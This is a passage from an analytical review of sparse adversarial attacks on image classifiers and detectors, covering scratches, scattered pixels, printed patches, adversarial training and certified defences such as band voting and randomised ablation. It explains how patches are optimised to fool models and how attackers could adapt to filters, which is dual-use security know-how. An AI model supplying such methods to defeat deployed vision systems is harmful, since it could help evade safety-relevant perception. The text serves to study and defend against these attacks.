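Jere and colleagues tested median filtering and JPEG compression on images that ResNet-50 misclassified because of the scratches they had added. They measured the recovery rate, the share of these images that regained the correct label. Giulivi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, later ran the same test on 979 ImageNet images.

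| Test | Median filter | JPEG, quality 85 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, two curves (Jere and colleagues) | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (Jere and colleagues) | 47.6% | 24.3 to 36.6% |
| ImageNet, three curves (Giulivi and colleagues) | 77.1% | 25.7 to 41.4% |

The first row is hard to take at face value. Median filtering lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 72.0%, so even with no scratch to remove, it causes errors on at least one in 18 of the images the network had classified correctly. The two-curve attack succeeded on about 70 of 100 images. If all 70 went into the filter test and were no more fragile than average, the chance of recovering every one would be about 2%. The sample was probably smaller, or the result unusually lucky. The paper doesn't give the sample size, but the CIFAR-10 percentages all fit a sample of 82 images.

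The later test is much more reliable. It confirms that median filtering works better than JPEG compression, but it does not show that filtering always works or that compression is useless. JPEG compression stores small blocks of the image as sums of wave patterns and rounds off the weaker ones. Both teams observed that scratches usually remain visible after compression, while the median filter removes most of their pixels.

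On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced accuracy even on unaltered images, from 93.9% to 80.0%, since a 3 by 3 neighbourhood can contain important detail in an image only 32 pixels wide. On ImageNet, Giulivi and colleagues measured smaller losses of 3.7 points for median filtering and 0.6 to 2.3 points for compression.

Clipping colour values back into the normal range is a much simpler defence against scratches that exceed it. In tests by Jere and colleagues, clipping restored the correct label for 66% of the ImageNet images and 53% of the CIFAR-10 images. JPEG compression recovered 76 to 82% of these images, but some of that success may come from clipping, because a JPEG file can't store values outside the range.

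In all these tests, the attacker optimised the scratches against the unfiltered network and the defender applied the filter afterwards. An attacker who queries a service with a built-in filter would see scores that already include the filter's effect, so a score-based search could adapt to it without any change to the method. A scratch two pixels wide, for instance, would survive the filter because it fills six of the nine values in a neighbourhood along its length. Giulivi and colleagues expect that filtering may not stop extended versions of their attack.

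Both papers tested filtering only on scratches, so the prediction that a median filter would stop scattered pixels more easily than patches is based on geometry rather than a side-by-side test.

### From pixels to stickers

Attacks on physical objects have to work without control over individual pixels. Giulivi and colleagues call a perturbation deployable if it stays on the target object and fits into one small connected region. A frame around the image fails to meet the first condition because it also covers the background, and scattered pixels fail to meet the second because they are not connected.

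One-pixel dots are also hard to reproduce through a camera. Suppose a traffic sign 60 cm wide fills half the width of a 224-pixel input. Each input pixel then covers about 5 mm of the sign, so a one-pixel change would be a 5 mm dot and a 4 by 4 patch would be a sticker about 2 cm wide. If the camera moves twice as far away, each input pixel covers about 11 mm. The dot now fills at most a quarter of a pixel, so its effect on that pixel falls by at least three quarters, as in the averaging example. The sticker can still fill four whole pixels, although its finer pattern blurs.

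Keeping its colour doesn't guarantee that a sticker still works. Patches optimised for one position usually fail after moving by a single pixel, as Gu and colleagues found. The usual remedy comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. Earlier researchers had printed adversarial glasses for a particular face and put stickers on stop signs. Brown and colleagues instead designed a patch that an attacker could add to any scene. They chose the patch p by solving

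> maximise over p: the average of log P( target label | image x with p inserted at position l after transformation t )

The average is taken over many images, positions, rotations and sizes, so the patch can't depend on exact alignment. The patch was optimised with white-box access to five networks, printed on an ordinary colour printer and laid on a table beside a banana. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards.

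In the same paper, the patch worked only some of the time on a phone app it was not designed for, and only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues had not optimised the colours for printing, which may be part of the reason. They also advise keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

Recent tests with printed patches mostly target object detectors, which draw a box around each object as well as naming it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a small pilot test of a patch optimised entirely in simulation. Without the patch, the detector YOLOv5 recognised the bottles in the test with over 90% confidence.

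| Bottle | Distance and angle | Detector's answer with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 cm, frontal | Chair (0.59) |
| Original | 50 cm, tilted by 10° | TV monitor (0.35) |
| New bottle 1 | 54 cm, frontal | Bottle (0.41), wrong box |
| New bottle 2 | 54 cm, frontal | Bottle (0.81), wrong box |

The paper counts all four as disruptions. An attack on an image classifier is judged only by the label, and by that standard the patch succeeded twice and failed on both new bottles.

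*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports a more systematic test. People wore printed patches of 24 by 24 cm, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and viewing angle, and the attack's success rate remained high throughout. With only 20 trials per combination, each success rate is uncertain. For example, 18 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%.

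Such repetition seems uncommon. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for presenting isolated successes and using measures that don't allow patches to be compared fairly. *AdvScene* (2026) adds that optimising a patch over many simulated views doesn't replace testing one fixed patch from many positions in a real scene.

None of these print tests compares a patch with a line or with scattered dots of the same area. The argument for patches in front of a camera is based on their geometry and on the success of printed patches. The hand-copied curves in *Adversarial Doodles* provide some support for lines too.

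### What people notice

Botocan and colleagues argue that changing less than 0.04% of the image makes an attack less perceptible to the human eye, but they did not test this on people. The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of visibility, because a white pixel counts the same on a black coat, where it is obvious, as on snow, where it is almost invisible. Pixels on a typical monitor are about a quarter of a millimetre wide, so a single bright one on a dark area is visible from a normal distance.

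Changing thousands of pixels can be less visible than changing one. Quiring and colleagues study image-scaling attacks that may change one pixel in nine. They describe the result as visually imperceptible because the attacker keeps the changes as small as possible and spreads them evenly. A magenta patch of 16 pixels would probably be more noticeable, even though it covers a tiny fraction of that area.

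It is less clear how the shapes compare at equal size. Sixteen pixels in a block form a visible square about a millimetre wide on the same monitor, while 16 scattered pixels might pass for dust or noise, or might be easier to notice because they appear in more places. Jere and colleagues suggest that a scratch may look like ordinary damage. Neither they nor Botocan and colleagues, Giulivi and colleagues or Brown and colleagues asked observers to find the changes, so their experiments don't show which shape is easiest to see.

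People can also notice a change without recognising it as an attack. Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dyed peace sign and found that it kept much of its effect on the classifier. They suggest that people may take such a patch for art, and point out that many systems run without anyone checking each image.

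## Does a defence against one shape work against the others?

A defence's success can also depend on the shape of the perturbation. A median filter, for example, erases isolated pixels but leaves most of a patch. Networks adversarially trained on scattered pixels resist full rows fairly well but large patches poorly, and the proof behind a certified patch defence usually doesn't cover more than a few scattered pixels.

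### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns. For each batch of training images, an attack looks for perturbations that raise the network's loss (a measure of its error), and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images:

> minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [ max over permitted δ of the loss on x + δ ]

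The attack has to run for every training batch, so it must be fast. Zhong and Liu use 20 steps of their white-box attack, Sparse-PGD. They also tried random search with 20 queries per image, but it was too weak to be useful. Their simpler training method, sAT, trains on only the altered images. The other, sTRADES, also uses the original images and penalises the network when its predictions for the two versions differ.

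Training against an attack that changes more pixels than the test attack can improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, with 20 scattered pixels changed in the test, robust accuracy was 34.0% after training with 20 pixels, 61.7% with 120 and 55.5% with 200. Changing more pixels probably makes up for the small number of steps in the training attack, until the images become too damaged to learn from.

### Twenty scattered pixels

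Zhong and Liu test each network with two white-box versions of Sparse-PGD and the black-box random search from Sparse-RS, each with up to 10,000 steps. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 scattered pixels and shows the black-box search results separately.

| Perturbations used in training | Accuracy without attack | Black-box search only | Combined attack |
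|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity limit (four networks) | 84.6 to 92.4% | 6.1 to 8.5% | 5.3 to 6.7% |
| l2 limit (four networks) | 89.8 to 95.2% | 10.5 to 18.8% | 4.9 to 14.1% |
| l1 limit (two networks) | 76.2 to 80.7% | 24.6 to 25.0% | 16.8 to 16.9% |
| Scattered pixels, older attack (two networks) | 77.5 to 90.0% | 2.9 to 4.9% | 2.4 to 4.5% |
| Scattered pixels, sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
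| Scattered pixels, sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The order of the first four rows roughly matches how far 20 strongly changed pixels exceed each training limit. Turning 20 pixels from black to white changes 60 colour values by 1 each. The largest change is then 32 times the l-infinity limit of 8/255, the Euclidean length is about 15 times the l2 limit of 0.5, and the l1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all colour changes, is five times the limit of 12.

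A defence trained on the right shape can still fail if the training attack is weak. The older white-box attack by Croce and Hein also changes scattered pixels, but it often gets stuck on poor choices. One network trained with it kept 85.1% accuracy under a weak sparse attack but only 4.5% under the combined attack.

On the sTRADES network, the combined figure of 61.7% comes almost entirely from the black-box search, because gradients don't lead to most of the successful perturbations. That search was still finding new successes when it reached 10,000 queries, so a longer search would lower the figure.

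### Rows and patches

Zhong and Liu also attacked these networks with full rows and patches. Their main results don't include full columns. In both tables below, each pair of percentages gives robust accuracy under the black-box search, then under the combined attack. The last column is for networks trained and tested on the same shape.

| CIFAR-10 attack | Pixels | Ordinary network | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the same shape |
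|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 20 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 61.8%, 61.7% | 61.8%, 61.7% |
| One full row | 32 | 22.5%, 1.0% | 83.1%, 53.9% | 85.9%, 77.3% |
| Two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 6.7%, 1.7% | 65.5%, 46.7% | 77.5%, 72.3% |
| One 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 7.5%, 1.7% | 56.4%, 26.7% | 72.9%, 55.9% |

| ImageNet-100 attack | Pixels | Ordinary network | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the same shape |
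|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 200 | 0.2%, 0.0% | 61.4%, 61.2% | 61.4%, 61.2% |
| One full row | 224 | 54.8%, 5.2% | 78.6%, 65.8% | 78.2%, 76.6% |
| Two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 13.0%, 4.0% | 27.8%, 10.0% | 64.0%, 35.8% |
| One 14 × 14 patch | 196 | unreliable | about 28%, 14.6% | 57.2%, 39.6% |

The paper gives figures for the ordinary network under the 14 by 14 patch, but four of the five are identical to those for the 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, which must be a copying error.

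Training a classifier on scattered-pixel attacks also protects it against the other shapes, but unevenly. On ImageNet-100, this training raised robust accuracy against attacks on a full row by about 61 points, compared with 71 points for training on rows. Against attacks with two patches, it raised robust accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 32 for training on patches. The protection transferred better to patches on CIFAR-10, where the patches are much smaller.

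The main results don't show whether protection also transfers in the other direction, from rows or patches to scattered pixels.

The black-box search fails to find many successful rows and patches, so these networks look safer against a black-box attacker. In one extreme case, a network had been trained on patches from an older attack called LOAP. With two patches on ImageNet-100, it classified 57.0% of the images correctly under the black-box search but none under the combined attack.

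### Is the protection against scattered pixels real?

Two 10 by 10 patches cover at most 200 pixels, so any perturbation allowed in the patch test is also allowed in the test with 200 scattered pixels. The network trained on scattered pixels has a robust accuracy of 10.0% against the patches, so its true robust accuracy against 200 scattered pixels is at most 10.0%. The measured figure is 61.2%, which means the scattered-pixel attacks missed successful perturbations on at least half of the test images.

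The same argument applies to the two 3 by 3 patches on CIFAR-10. If both tests used the same sTRADES network, as they seem to have, its true robust accuracy against 20 scattered pixels is at most 46.7% rather than 61.7%.

The poor result against patches therefore means that the network was never as robust to scattered pixels as the measurements indicated. It may also reflect a failure to generalise to a new shape. The training may have made the network robust to the kinds of scattered perturbations that current searches find, while leaving it vulnerable to concentrated ones.

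Training on scattered pixels also reverses which shape works better for a black-box attacker. On the ordinary ImageNet-100 network, 200 scattered pixels leave 0.2% of the images correctly classified and two patches leave 13.0%. On the network trained on scattered pixels, the same attacks leave 61.4% correctly classified with scattered pixels and 27.8% with patches.

A better test of robustness to scattered pixels would also include attacks using every contiguous shape that fits within the pixel budget. It would count an image as robust only if none of the attacks succeeded.

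### Faster training

Cutting the attack on each training batch from 20 steps to one would make training roughly ten times faster, since each batch would need about two passes through the network instead of 21. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 scattered pixels. Robust accuracy fell from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES and from 36.2% to zero for sAT.

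The collapse of sAT is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones. After one-step training with 20 pixels, the network correctly classified 77.5% of the original images and 90.4% of those altered by the one-step attack, but none under the combined attack.

Under l-infinity and l2 limits, this problem usually arises because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also holds for scattered pixels by scaling the perturbations down to several smaller sizes. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so weaker versions of the same changes didn't work either. The stronger attack also made its changes mostly in different places. They conclude that one-step training fails because the attack chooses the wrong pixels.

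A larger training budget helps in 20-step training, but it didn't make one-step sAT robust. With a budget of 120 pixels, one-step sAT still had a robust accuracy of zero, and its accuracy on the original images fell to 32.5%.

Their theoretical explanation is that the most damaging perturbation can change abruptly during training. A small adjustment to the weights may make an entirely different set of pixels the best one to attack, which abruptly changes the direction in which training should move the weights. The size of this change depends partly on how far apart two permitted perturbations can be. With the limits that Zhong and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, the greatest possible Euclidean distance is 1.0 under the l2 limit, about 3.5 under the l-infinity limit, 6.9 under the l1 limit and 26.8 for 120 scattered pixels.

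Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Fast-LS-l0, makes the loss smoother. It combines the trade-off between original and altered images with soft labels, which might assign 90% to "dog" and spread the rest over other classes instead of giving "dog" 100%. They report that this prevents the collapse and narrows the gap between one-step and 20-step training. The method reduces the computation needed for training, but it is designed for scattered pixels and doesn't address transfer to patches.

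### Voting over bands of the image

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no permitted perturbation can change the label, whatever search method, query budget or colours the attacker uses.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use voting to prove robustness to patches. The classifier predicts a label from one small part of the image at a time, and the label with the most votes becomes the final prediction. A patch can influence only the votes from parts that it touches.

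A 32 by 32 image has 32 vertical bands four columns wide, one starting at each column, if bands that reach the right edge continue at the left. In the simplest version of the defence, each band contributes one vote. A single pixel lies in four bands, and a shape that spans m neighbouring columns touches m + 3 bands, up to the maximum of 32.

Suppose the attacker's pixels touch t bands. In the worst case, all t bands had voted for the correct label and now vote for its closest rival. The correct label loses t votes and the rival gains t, so the lead shrinks by 2t. The label is therefore safe if

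> votes for the correct label − votes for the closest rival > 2t

A 5 by 5 patch touches 5 + 3 = 8 bands, so the lead must exceed 16 votes. If the vote is 25 to 7, the attacker can reduce it to 17 to 15 but can't change the winner. If it is 24 to 8, the attacker can force a tie.

| Perturbation | Changed pixels | Bands touched | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line | 25 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 8 | 16 |
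| Two pixels, well apart | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Horizontal line | 25 | 28 | 56 (impossible) |
| Eight pixels, four columns apart | 8 | 32 | 64 (impossible) |

The winning class can lead by at most 32 votes, so this defence can't certify any image against a perturbation that touches 16 or more bands, as four well-spaced pixels do.

A certificate for a 5 by 5 patch therefore also covers any two scattered pixels, since they too touch at most eight bands. It covers all 25 pixels of the patch only because they are close together, so it gives no guarantee against three or more pixels in arbitrary positions. An attack with eight scattered pixels may still fail, because the votes from the bands it touches may still be correct, but the certificate doesn't rule out its success.

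Contiguous shapes differ just as much. The height of a perturbation doesn't matter, so the same certificate covers five full adjacent columns, or 160 pixels. But it doesn't cover a horizontal line of six pixels, and even a unanimous vote couldn't certify a horizontal line of 13. Horizontal bands would protect well against rows but poorly against columns.

### Randomised ablation

A defence against scattered pixels has to hide pixels in a different way. Randomised ablation shows the classifier a random set of individual pixels, hides the rest, and repeats the process many times. The final label is again the one with the most votes.

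Suppose each vote uses 64 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker changes k pixels, the probability that a random set includes at least one of them is

> Δ = 1 − C(1024 − k, 64) / C(1024, 64)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from n. Only these votes can change, so the label is safe if the correct label's share of the votes exceeds its closest rival's by more than 2Δ. For eight changed pixels, Δ is 0.404, so the lead must exceed 81% of the votes.

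The formula depends on the number of changed pixels but not on their positions, so the guarantee is the same for every shape. With 64 visible pixels, the guarantee can cover up to ten changed pixels. The table compares the lead each defence needs, as a share of all votes.

| Perturbation | 32 vertical bands | Random sets of 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, well apart | 50% | 24% |
| Eight pixels, four columns apart | Impossible | 81% |
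| Row segment of eight pixels | 69% | 81% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 50% | Impossible |
| Full column of 32 pixels | 25% | Impossible |

Randomised ablation can protect against a few pixels anywhere, while bands can protect against many pixels that are close together. Neither replaces the other.

Randomised ablation estimates the vote from a sample because there are far too many sets of 64 pixels to try them all, so its certificates hold only with high probability. The band certificates are deterministic because a defender can evaluate all 32 bands.

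### How many images can a defence certify?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a defence classifies correctly and for which it proves that no permitted attack can change the label. For 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's defence reached up to about 57.6%, with around 83.8% accuracy on unattacked images. An earlier certified defence reached at most 30.3%, with 47.8% accuracy on unattacked images.

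The adversarially trained network for the same patch size has a robust accuracy of 55.9% and an accuracy of 89.5% without an attack. Its robust accuracy is close to the guaranteed 57.6%, but a better attack could lower it. The defence with the guarantee is about six percentage points less accurate without an attack and needs many passes through the network for each image.

According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), later methods combined this kind of vote with vision transformers, which made it faster and improved certified accuracy without a substantial loss of ordinary accuracy.

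*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) criticises PatchGuard, another certified defence, because its guarantee disappears entirely for patches larger than the size it was designed for. With bands, each column added to the patch's width raises the required lead by only two votes.

### Verifying a network without changing how it works

Voting defences change how the classifier makes its decision, whereas verification means trying to prove that an existing network is robust. Verifying a network against patches by checking every position separately is slow. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the position as one of the unknowns in a single optimisation problem.

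They divide the image into small, non-overlapping groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups. This resembles a limit on the group l0 norm, except that the groups form a fixed grid. The change within each group can have a Euclidean length of at most ε. The program then looks for the change that most favours a chosen wrong label over the correct one. If even that change can't put the wrong label ahead, no allowed change can make the network choose that label.

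Choosing the groups exactly is slow, so Nakagawa and colleagues replace the choice with a limit on the total:

> sum over all groups of the Euclidean length of the change in that group ≤ k × ε

This condition, called Group-Lasso, permits every attack in the original problem and some others. With k = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, the attacker may change one group by 0.1 or two groups by 0.05 each. A proof of robustness under the looser condition therefore also holds for the original problem, but the method may fail to find a proof for a network that is robust.

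To measure the loss, they used handwritten digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels and networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units each. The time per problem fell from 6.64 seconds to 0.036 on the smallest network and from 116 seconds to 0.081 on the largest. In a test on 50 images, the looser condition changed the result by only 0.34% on average. These networks labelled 44 to 53% of the digits correctly, so they served only to compare the calculations.

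The main test used full 28 by 28 digits, groups of four pixels and 100 images per network. The smaller network has two hidden layers of 20 units, and the larger has three layers of 100. The table shows the share of images for which each method proved that the attacker couldn't produce the chosen wrong label by changing one group of pixels. Bounded-MILP and CROWN are older verifiers.

| Network and training | ε | Group-Lasso | Bounded-MILP | CROWN |
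|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary | 0.02 | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Smaller, adversarial | 0.10 | 91% | 70% | 47% |
| Larger, ordinary | 0.02 | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| Larger, adversarial | 0.30 | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Group-Lasso does best on three of the four networks, but both older verifiers beat it by 15 points on the larger network with ordinary training. The comparison also seems to favour Group-Lasso, because the older methods have to prove robustness against a much broader attack that can change the whole image.

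The 91% figure isn't comparable with the 57.6% for voting, because the 91% figure concerns only one wrong label per image and the changes are faint. With ε = 0.10, an attacker who changes all four pixels of a group equally can move each by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the patches elsewhere in this literature can take any colour.

The grid also limits what the proof covers. If the groups are 2 by 2 squares, a patch of that size fits into one group at only 196 of its 729 possible positions. At the other positions it overlaps two or four groups, so certifying every position would require k = 4.

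Unlike the vote over bands, this method can cover patches and scattered pixels with the same proof. An attacker who may change ten groups can also change ten single pixels anywhere in the image, each by up to ε. With k = 10, Group-Lasso succeeded on 83% of the images for the smaller ordinary network and 80% for the smaller adversarially trained one. Both guarantees hold only for faint changes, so they don't cover the few-pixel attacks, which depend on strong changes.

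Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small images and fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The calculation uses a square matrix with a row for each input value and each hidden unit. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the input values alone would give the matrix more than 22 billion entries. Verifying ResNet-50 or CLIP this way would need a very different solver.
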